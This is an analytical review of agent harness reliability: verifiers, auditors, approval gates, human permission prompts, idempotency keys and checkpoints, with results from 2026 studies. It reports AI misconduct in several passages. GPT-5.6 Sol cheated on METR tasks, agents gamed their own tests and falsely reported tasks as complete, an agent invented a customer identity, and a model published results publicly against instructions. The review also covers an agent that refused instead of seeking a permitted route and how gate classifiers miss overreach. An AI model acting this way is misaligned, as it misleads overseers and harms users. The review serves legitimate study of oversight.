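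The 48-point reduction differs from the 37-point difference in the earlier table because the two figures average the same kind of data differently. When we match runs by model, task and repetition and count every pair equally, the reduction is 37 points. When we count every model equally, it is 47 points, and leaving out the one task that changes nothing in the shop's records brings it to 48. Claude Haiku causes most of the gap. It had only ten pairs, all of which went from a false pass to none, but it counts for a sixth of the equal-model average. Without it, that average falls to 36 points.

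The formula also counts a correct result as a success even if the verifier withheld it, which happened in about 7% of runs. If the shop loses the full value of those results, then with V at $20 and L at $2 the verifier avoids about $0.97 of losses per run but throws away about $1.40 of good work. A person could review the rejected results instead, but the verifier rejected 43% of all runs. At $2 per review, that would cost $0.86 per run, more than 100 times the cost of the verifier.

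### Sending work back for repair

The same experiment included a harness that evaluated the work and let the agent repair it. This harness cost twice as much as the minimal one and did not raise the overall success rate. Claude Haiku improved from no successes in 11 runs to 6 in 13, but the other five models did the same or worse. So feedback alone is not enough, and the details of the check seem to matter.

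Anthropic described a much more elaborate repair loop in March 2026. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator builds the app, and an evaluator tests it. Anthropic's engineer separated the generator from the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work when asked to judge it, even when it was plainly mediocre.

In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before writing any code, it agreed with the evaluator on a "sprint contract" that set out what the feature should do and how to test it. One contract, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. Once the feature was built, the evaluator used the app in a browser as a user would and checked the database. If the work fell below the threshold on any of several measures, the evaluator sent it back with a list of faults.

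At first, the evaluator found real problems but then gave reasons to approve the work anyway, and it rarely tested unusual cases. The engineer read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this, its grading seemed reasonable.

He asked the harness and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked fine, but its games did not respond to the controls. The harness produced games he could play, although one level had a wall he couldn't get past, and it cost more than 20 times as much. He ran each only once, and the harness's planner had enlarged the specification to 16 features, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

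The engineer later tried to simplify the harness. When he cut it drastically, it no longer performed as well and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing one part at a time. For Opus 4.6, he stopped dividing the work into sprints, dropped the contracts, and had the evaluator check the whole app after the build instead of checking each feature. He kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious apps without it.

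He tested the simpler version on a request for a music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator took up most of that time. The evaluator still caught important gaps. In the first round it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the second it found that the record button captured no sound.

Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks the model can't do reliably alone. This is plausible, since work that is nearly always right has few errors to catch. But the conclusion rests on one engineer's reading of the logs and outputs, not on a comparison of success rates with and without the evaluator.

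### An auditor that inspects the environment

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar loop on standard benchmarks. The harness divides each round among three roles, normally played by the same model.

1. A manager, which can't see or touch the computer, reads a record of the task's progress and writes a contract for the next piece of work. The contract states the goal, the acceptance criteria and what the agent must not change.
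2. An executor carries out the contract in a fresh context and reports what it did.
3. An auditor receives the contract and the executor's report, but not the steps behind the report. It inspects the files, screens, logs or running programs and decides whether the work is complete, incomplete or blocked.

The manager can mark an item as completed only if the audit supports it. The auditor may not change anything. The harness monitors the files during the audit, and if the auditor alters one, its report no longer counts as support. A task can go through up to 25 rounds.

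In one task, the agent had to investigate a fault in Airflow, a program that schedules data processing, and save screenshots of particular views. The executor saved the wrong view under the right file name. Checking only that the file existed would have missed the error, but the auditor looked at the image, and the manager then ordered a new screenshot.

The table gives the share of tasks completed in full. The baseline is Claude Code in the first two rows and the benchmark's official result in the last two.

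| Benchmark and model | Baseline | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens compared with baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | not reported |

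The first two rows are the best evidence because both harnesses used Claude Code to do the work. WeaveBench has 114 tasks that mix desktop programs with the command line. A model scores each task from 0 to 1, and the pass threshold is 0.8. The average score rose less than the pass rate, from 0.70 to 0.84, so part of the 29-point gain came from tasks whose scores moved from just below the threshold to just above it.

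The OSWorld comparisons are weaker. The official agents could only use the mouse and keyboard, one action at a time, whereas LongHorizon-Harness could also run commands. With Opus 4.7, it completed eight tasks that the baseline had not, but failed three that the baseline had completed. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. The paper's abstract gives slightly different percentages for this comparison, 20.0% and 34.3%, but the scores for individual tasks match the table.

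Ma, Huang and colleagues report no tests of their harness with individual parts removed. Compared with Claude Code alone, the harness adds contracts, a progress record, fresh contexts and an auditor, and on two benchmarks it also uses far more tokens. The auditor used 19% to 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark. Without tests that remove individual parts, we can't tell whether the auditor produced a similar share of the gain, or whether fresh contexts and smaller pieces of work would have been enough.

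Terminal-Bench results by category suggest where audits help. System administration, where the auditor can check whether a program is installed or a service is running, improved from 16 successes in 27 runs to 24. Data science fell from 19 of 24 to 16, and mathematics from 11 of 12 to 9. These losses are small enough to be due to chance, but the researchers offer a reason for some of them. When success depends on a hidden threshold or an unstated convention, the manager can write the wrong criteria, and the auditor can then confirm that the work meets them.

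### Checking early or at the end

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated search to decide where to put checks. A language model reads a few failed runs, finds where each error began and proposes a change to that part of the harness. The search keeps a set of changes only if the set improves results on the development tasks. The researchers ran the search separately for each of five benchmarks.

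The checks that remain in the harness all run before the agent finishes. On AMA-Bench, a set of questions about long records of an agent's work, the harness compares each note with its source when saving it. In development, this check repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, a judge checks claims when the harness combines evidence from several searches. On UltraHorizon, where the agent has to discover the rules of a simulated world, the harness tests each proposed rule against the recorded observations before accepting the agent's answer.

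Checks of finished answers did worse. The next table shows the results in development when a model reviewed answers or claims and could change them.

| Check | Answers changed | Improved | Made worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMA-Bench, every answer | 82 | 5 | 9 |
| AMA-Bench, only questions about counts and states | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| LoCoMo, every answer | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| LoCoMo, claims in any answer | 17 | 0 | 3 |

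In three of the six LoCoMo answers that got worse in the third row, the auditor replaced a correct answer with a statement that it couldn't confirm one. This is a particular danger when most answers are already right. If a share a of answers is correct, and a check repairs a fraction r of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction s of the right ones, it helps only if

(1 − a)r > a × s.

About 80% of the answers on LoCoMo were right, so the check would raise accuracy only if it corrected wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it made right answers wrong.

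The counts are too small to establish that final checks do harm in general. The two auditors that reviewed every answer together improved 7 answers and damaged 15. If improvement and damage were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time. The auditors also ran on small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In whole runs on LoCoMo, a version with both auditors scored slightly higher than the version the search kept, 82.2% compared with 80.3%. Parashar and colleagues put more weight on the comparison of individual answers because the two versions also differed in other ways.

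The evidence for early checks is stronger, because the researchers switched some of them off at test time and changed nothing else. On UltraHorizon's grid puzzles, this lowered the average score from 70.8 to 64.1, while the original harness scored 56.5. On LoCoMo, it lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2%, while the original harness scored 71.5%. Those checks therefore accounted for about half of the improvement over the original harness on each test, and the score fell in all three repetitions of both.

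One likely reason is that an early check can prevent later errors. A wrong note on AMA-Bench can cause wrong answers to every question that depends on it, and correcting the note fixes them all. The early checks also compared a specific claim with a piece of evidence, whereas the final auditors had to reconsider the whole answer.

An early check can still hinder the agent. When the researchers used the first version of UltraHorizon's rule check without other changes, the agent submitted an answer in only two of six development runs because it couldn't write rules that passed. After they gave it tables of its observations, it submitted in five. Another check held back an answer in every run and lowered the score by ten points. An agent can learn from a rejection that its rule is wrong, but it still needs evidence to find the right one.

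On Terminal-Bench, the search kept a rule that requires the agent to write down what its repair should preserve, and to write a script that tests this, before it edits a file. The rule had no edits to block during development because another part of the harness had already told the agent to do both, so its effect is unknown.

### When the verifier repeats the mistake

A verifier adds little if it relies on the same mistaken information as the agent. Suppose a verifier catches 60% of wrong refunds. A second verifier with independent errors would catch 60% of the rest, raising the total to 84%. But if both verifiers work from the same incorrect summary of the refund policy, the second may pass every wrong refund the first one missed, leaving the total at 60%.

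This probably explains part of DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor result in the retail experiment. The verifier was the same model and received only the end of the conversation, including the agent's own statement of what it had done. A capable agent that has misread the policy will usually describe its actions consistently, so the conversation contains little sign of the error. The experiment didn't test a verifier with database access, which would have shown how much the missing evidence mattered.

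Parashar and colleagues saw the problem when agents wrote checks for their own code on Terminal-Bench. Some agents calculated the expected answer with the same formula as the code they were testing, so a wrong formula passed the check. Others decided that a failing check was faulty. A separate reviewer found real bugs, but fixing them did not help the code pass any more of the benchmark's hidden tests.

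Using a different model for the verifier may help, but new evidence seems more important. In LongHorizon-Harness, the executor and the auditor were the same model, yet the auditor could still notice a wrong screenshot because it opened the file. It had no such advantage when the contract was wrong, because both roles worked from the same contract. Evidence doesn't help if the verifier ignores it, as agents did in most of the failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined.

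### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can also satisfy a verifier without doing what the verifier is meant to measure. If the shop's harness counts a request as complete once the ticket is closed, the agent can close the ticket without paying anyone. A coding agent can write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. More tests of the same kind may not help, because the agent can make the program recognise those inputs too.

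Cheating can be common enough to make a benchmark score almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model broke the rules or exploited a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Research & Development World gives the 50% time horizon under three ways of scoring those attempts.

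| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its runs are the same. Leaving out the cheating still gives an uncertain estimate, because it removes much of the data on the longest tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

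The 11.3-hour estimate counts every detected cheat as a failure. That is the right treatment for someone who wants to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's output, because the work is not what they asked for. The estimate may still be too high for that purpose, since any cheating that METR missed counts as success. As a measure of what the model is capable of, 11.3 hours may be too low, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly. A harness that relied only on the task's automatic score would have accepted all of the cheating attempts as finished.

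## Approval gates before an action

An approval gate reviews an action before it takes effect, so a correct refusal prevents the damage. A final verifier can only reject the result afterwards, and Zhang, Xu and Chen point out that this may leave refunds and cancellations in place.

A gate has less evidence than a final check, though. A final check can use the payment record, but at a gate the reviewer has only a proposed payment and must predict its effect. A gate may also review hundreds of actions in a run, so its delays and mistakes add up. Reviewing only actions that are hard to undo can limit both. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could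 be higher in a shop.

### What happens at the gate

Suppose the shop's agent proposes to pay the customer £78. The reviewer, which can be a rule, a model or a person, approves the payment, refuses it, requests more evidence or refers the decision to someone else. A rule might send every refund above £50 to a person. After a refusal, the harness normally gives the agent the reason, and the agent can propose something else, ask the customer a question or give up.

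The reason for a refusal matters because an agent that learns only that £78 was refused may try £70 next, when the problem is that it has misread the policy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that users be able to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that uses all three kinds of reviewer:

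1. Rules permit actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that the user has allowed in advance.
2. Rules also permit edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. A model, the classifier, reviews everything else, including most commands and web requests. It gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about actions that this first pass flags.
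4. If the classifier refuses, the harness returns the reason to Claude and tells it to find a safer method without working around the block.
5. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops Claude and asks a person. If there is nobody to ask, it ends the run.

The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action.

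In tests on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly block two calls on average in a run of 500, and if the errors were independent, only about 13% of such runs would have no wrongly blocked calls. A gate that ended the run the first time it blocked a call would therefore cause many harness failures. The gate also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

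### Removing the gate from a business agent

In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing a harness's approval gate. Their agents worked in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage staff records, equipment and technical faults. The harness turns the company's written policies into code. Before each action, a separate agent collects the facts that the policy depends on, such as how many open faults an employee is already handling, so the code doesn't rely on the acting agent's claims. The code then permits the action, requires more evidence or blocks it, and the acting agent must revise any action that isn't permitted.

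The table gives results for GLM-5.3-Flash on 20 test tasks. Some tasks were impossible under the policy, and the agent completed those by declining them.

| Harness | Completed | Followed policy throughout | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full harness | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Without the approval code | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Without knowledge of hidden side effects | 55% | 85% | 40% |

Removing the approval code did not change task completion, but it lowered policy compliance by five percentage points. With 20 tasks, that is a difference of one task, which could easily be due to chance. The agent could still read the policies in its prompt, so the comparison measures only the benefit of enforcing rules the agent already had.

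The last row shows how much the gate depends on the information available to it. ServiceNow changes some records automatically, and the response it returns to the agent doesn't include these changes. In one example, assigning equipment to an employee also changes the equipment's priority, so a later transfer that looks acceptable violates the policy. The full harness has a list of such side effects, learned from earlier runs. Without that list, the agent broke the policy in three of the 20 tasks with the gate still in place.

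A gate can also prevent violations by stopping work that the agent could have completed another way. Gao and colleagues compared a plain ReAct loop with their harness before it had learned any side effects, using four models on the same 20 tasks. Of the 80 attempts with each system, the number that followed policy rose from 53 with the plain loop to 73 with the harness, but the number completed fell from 40 to 34. Attempts that did both rose from 23 to 28, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accounted for the whole net gain. With GPT-5.6-Terra, every attempt in the harness followed policy, but completions fell from 11 to 7. The researchers observe that when an action raises a policy concern, this model often stops instead of looking for a permitted alternative. The harness also adds record-keeping and other agents, so these figures don't isolate the gate's effect.

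### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of a gate in *The Verifier Tax*, using 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They ran two small open-weight models three times on each task. In the baseline, the harness carried out every tool call immediately. In the gated version, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that was given the shop's or airline's rules. If the verifier refused an action, the agent received the verifier's criticism and could try again. After three refusals in one turn, the harness carried out the last proposed action anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs across the two designs with a verifier.

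An audit then separated successes that followed the rules from successes that broke them, for example by changing an order before checking the customer's identity. Each cell gives the overall success rate, then the rate of success without violations, in percent.

| Model and tasks | No gate | Gate | Tokens compared with no gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 23.3 / 0.0 | 2.8 times as many |
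| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 25.3 / 4.7 | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 2.9 | 2.0 times as many |

The gate barely changed safety or success, though the paper presents the result as a trade-off between them. Only GLM-4-9B on airline tasks gained more than a point of rule-abiding success. The agents used at least twice as many tokens, some of them for the added planner.

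In one airline run, the verifier blocked the agent when it tried to change a booking without checking the customer's identity. The agent then asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode before completing the change. In a retail run without the gate, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted the invented identity, and the benchmark scored the run as a success.

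Invented identifiers like this made up most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations. Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94% of this model's forbidden proposals in retail, yet its safe success rate was below 1%. This is partly because a run counts as safe only if no violation gets through. If an agent attempted ten violations and the gate caught each with a probability of 94%, it would catch all ten in only 54% of runs. The rest of the gap is probably because the verifier and the audit checked for different things. A verifier that reads text can't reliably determine whether an identifier came from the shop's records. The audit may also have been too strict, since it found a violation in all of GPT-OSS-20B's roughly 73 retail successes without the gate.

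Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results. Ordinary code could run this check, but they didn't test it.

They also conclude that agents rarely recover from a refusal, but their figures suggest that these agents mostly failed even without one. In the two designs with a verifier, the success rate was 21.3% for runs with no refusals or tool errors and 18.7% for runs with refusals but no tool errors. Only runs with both did much worse, at 7.7%. For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the finding that agents almost never recover from a safety refusal is based on three cases.

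The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely on two other benchmarks, but neither replicates these figures. A stronger model might respond to refusals much better than these two models did.

### How well people review actions

Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Measuring how closely people read the prompts requires showing them a command they ought to refuse.

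Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. The company gave the same commands to its classifier.

| | Classifier refused | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
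| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone, so adding a second reviewer who rarely refuses anything helps little.

People also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up more of the group that reached 50. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code may do better. Anthropic also sells the product that the results favour. Even so, the 13.6% catch rate would have to rise a lot before human approval became a strong safeguard.

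Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

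Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people did much better in a different setting. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on each action themselves blocked about 60% of those seven, and an automatic reviewer blocked about 54%.

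The higher catch rate isn't surprising, because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. In Anthropic's study, a single dangerous command appeared in a series of routine ones.

A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent proposed something. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 went through under "allow" rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but fewer prompts alone didn't lead to better decisions.

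### Why routine approval weakens a gate

A person who sees 100 harmless requests learns that "yes" is nearly always the right answer. Reading the next request carefully takes time and seldom changes the decision. Eventually the person approves without reading, and the gate adds delay but little protection. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from a study of 12 people that users often don't notice these lapses. A harness that learns permissions from past approvals may therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as the user's preferences.

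A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without any prompt. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the program does. These are all reports of failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

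In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. This may well be a better use of attention, but an interruption doesn't help if the agent has already sent a payment. The differences may also not be due to experience alone, since people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave early.

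Some products ask for human attention only on the actions that need it most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before consequential actions, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back to a person, who may correct its details before it runs. In the shop, that person could change £78 to £18 rather than just refuse the payment.

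### Permitted actions in a wrong plan

A gate works best when the action itself and a few reliable facts are enough to show that the action is bad. A rule that checks the payment record can stop the harness from paying the same refund twice. Rules can also block a refund above the agent's limit, or a change to an order when the customer has not yet proved her identity.

The original refund errors are harder for a gate to catch. A rule that lets the agent pay up to £100 without asking would allow both the mistaken £78 and the mistaken 18p. Like a final verifier, the gate could catch the £78 error only by working out the right amount itself. Anthropic's classifier shows the same difficulty. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a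 proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Reviewing the plan may catch more decision failures than reviewing each action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect changed preferences rather than mistakes, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a plan. But approving the plan at the start doesn't help if the agent later departs from it.

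Another option is to review the actions together. Suppose the shop's customer complains three times about the same £60 teapot, and the agent pays her £40 each time. Each payment is within the limit, but she receives £120 for a £60 item. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a deployment in which reviewing single actions proved inadequate. During limited internal use, a model built for long runs took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't anticipated. In one case, it published results on a public site after a user had told it to post them only to the company's internal chat.

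OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that assesses what the whole sequence of actions is leading to. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no detection rates or count of false alarms, and the replay tested known incidents, which are easier to catch than new ones.

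## Retries, checkpoints and voting on steps

Server restarts and lost connections can interrupt a run that lasts for days, however good the agent's choices are. If the harness has saved nothing, the agent has to start again. Abnormal's *Agent Reliability Is a Distributed Systems Problem* describes this problem in an agent that the security company uses to classify email. The company's first system treated each investigation as a single job and recorded no progress within it, so an agent that failed after several steps had to repeat them all.

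### Resuming a run from its record

Durable execution avoids this repetition. As Prakash explains in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), the harness records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning, but the harness supplies the recorded results of completed steps instead of running them again. This restores the program's state from before the crash.

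Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the server restarts in the second week, the harness reads the quotes, the approval and the order from its record, and the agent goes back to waiting without ordering the parts again.

The record has to include the model's replies, because a model can answer the same prompt differently the second time. Without them, the resumed program might choose a different supplier after it has already placed an order. morling.dev's *building durable execution engine with sqlite* adds that model calls are slow and expensive to repeat.

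A restart still loses whatever the harness had not stored. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation for a platform that hosts agents, says that a restart preserves stored data, schedules and checkpoints but loses variables in memory and unfinished network requests. Unfinished requests are the hardest to deal with, because the other service may already have acted on them.

Suppose the shop's harness crashes while refunding £18 for the mug. If it pays first and records the payment afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves no record, and the resumed run pays again. If it records the payment first, a crash can leave a record of a payment that never happened, and the resumed run skips the refund. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tests both orders and finds that neither is reliable. The harness also needs support from the payment service, such as a lasting record of payments that the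 harness can check.

### Retrying an action that may have happened

The same uncertainty arises without a crash whenever a reply is lost. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request with each key and answers any repeat with the original result. If both attempts to refund the mug have the key "4417-mug", the customer gets £18 only once.

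*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action by mistake. The tests used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and made selected requests go wrong in various ways. Each service logged every effect, so the scoring didn't depend on the agent's account of what it had done. The tests covered 25,930 runs by nine models in several harnesses. The table shows how often the frontier models duplicated an action after being told to do everything exactly once.

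| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
| --- | --- |
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service was still processing it when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, these models checked whether the action had gone through and did not retry it. Weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of such runs. When the request was still in progress, the check found nothing, so the agent sent the request again and both went through.

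Li proves that checking alone can't solve this second problem. If the first payment request never arrived, the agent must eventually send another to finish the task. If the first request is only slow, the agent sees the same thing until the payment appears, so it sends another then too. Waiting longer works if the delay has a known limit. In one set of tests, with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour per run worked less well than idempotency keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also finds that checking before a retry reduces duplicates, but a slow request can defeat any check of this kind.

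When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. By contrast, automatic retries by the harness reduced the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. Otherwise, changing the harness while keeping the same model made almost no difference.

Li caused the faults deliberately, so these rates measure what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur. An agent's final report is also poor evidence that a run went correctly, because agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

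### When the agent rewrites the request

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate only if the retry uses the same key. Ordinary software can resend an identical request, but an agent often writes a new one. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied this in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, using AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing short programs. A program might add an item to a shopping cart, create an address and then fail while placing the order. The first two changes remain, but the agent sees only an error, so it rewrites the program and runs it again.

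The failures in this study arose naturally from the agents' own code. Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 cases in which a program had apparently changed something before failing. Using the databases, they confirmed the change in 145 of them and could judge what followed in 143. In 30 of those, the agent's later actions did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting the sample to match the full collection, they estimate the rate of such lasting harm at 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

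Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an earlier effect and four deleted the user's data, for example by emptying a cart that the user had filled before the run. The other six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Trofimov and Novikov point out that some of these new mistakes may be planning errors that the crash didn't cause. Older models also dominate the collection, and nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping app, so the rate could be quite different with newer models or in other apps.

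They then tested whether labels chosen by the model would help, in a pilot with 17 of these failures and a small model, GPT-OSS-20B. The agent did harm in six cases without labels, and in five when a wrapper around the tools used the labels to block repeats. When the wrapper also rejected every action without a label, the agent did harm in seven. The model tended to give the same operation a new label after rewriting its code, so the wrapper treated the operation as new.

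Keys worked much better in Li's experiment, probably because the agents there usually had to retry a single request instead of rewriting a whole program. Most of Li's models were probably also more capable than GPT-OSS-20B. The pilot was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from keys and used only one prompt.

The harness could instead build the key from the content of the request. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but in none of the six with a new mistake. It would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 of the confirmed cases. In the shop, if a customer returns two identical mugs from one order, the two £18 refund requests may look the same, and the harness would then block the second. A key that identifies the particular item avoids this, but it must be assigned correctly before the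 first attempt.

### What a restored checkpoint leaves unchanged

A harness can also return to an earlier checkpoint to undo a mistake, but this restores only what the checkpoint contains. Suppose the shop's agent has paid the customer £78, and the harness restores the agent's state from before the payment. The customer still has the £78, but the agent's context no longer includes the payment. If the agent then correctly decides that she is owed £18, it may pay that as well, and she receives £96. To prevent the second payment, the harness must keep a record of payments outside the checkpoint. Someone still has to recover the £60 overpaid the first time.

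Experiments can avoid the problem by also restoring the environment. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, does this before each recovery attempt.

Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't repair a bad plan. If the agent had misread the refund policy before the harness saved its state, the restored state will include the misreading. Durable execution has the same weakness, because it treats the model's reply "refund the whole order" as a completed step, and the harness reuses that reply after every crash.

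Restoring a checkpoint from before an agent misread a policy lets it try again, but with the same model and the same information. If the agent misreads the policy 80% of the time, it will misread it again in about 80% of restored runs. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Claude annotated.

A resumed run can be wrong even if every recorded step was right, because the world may have changed. Prakash notes that a supplier may raise its price while the agent waits. *Safe to Resume?* gives the example of a decision that refers to the current time without recording it. Suppose a customer reports a broken mug 29 days after delivery, within the shop's thirty-day limit, and the run crashes and resumes three days later. If the agent compares the delivery date with the current date instead of the date of the report, it will wrongly refuse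 the refund.

### Removing parts of a robot's harness

An agent can get stuck without any crash, for example by repeating an action that isn't working. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2*, tested three harness parts that deal with such problems in simulated household robots. "System 2" is their name for the model that decides what the robot should do. Fixed software carries out the movements, and it works reliably except where the researchers introduce a fault. The three parts are:

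- Evidence memory keeps a written record of what the robot has seen and what it still has to find out.
- Recovery compares images from before and after each action. If the expected change hasn't happened, it prompts the model to look again or retry.
- Loop-breaking limits repeated searches, scans and retries. When the robot reaches a limit, the harness restricts its tools so that the model has to choose something else.

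The researchers removed one part at a time from a harness running Qwen3.8-27B and tested each version on 420 tasks in the BEHAVIOR simulator and 450 in the ProcTHOR simulator. Routine tasks state what the robot must do. Inspection tasks require the robot to find something out, such as which dishes are dirty. In recovery tasks, either something is wrong at the start, an action fails, or the scene changes unexpectedly. Combined tasks join several smaller ones. Each cell gives the success rate in BEHAVIOR, then in ProcTHOR, in percent.

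| Harness | Routine | Inspection | Recovery | Combined | All tasks |
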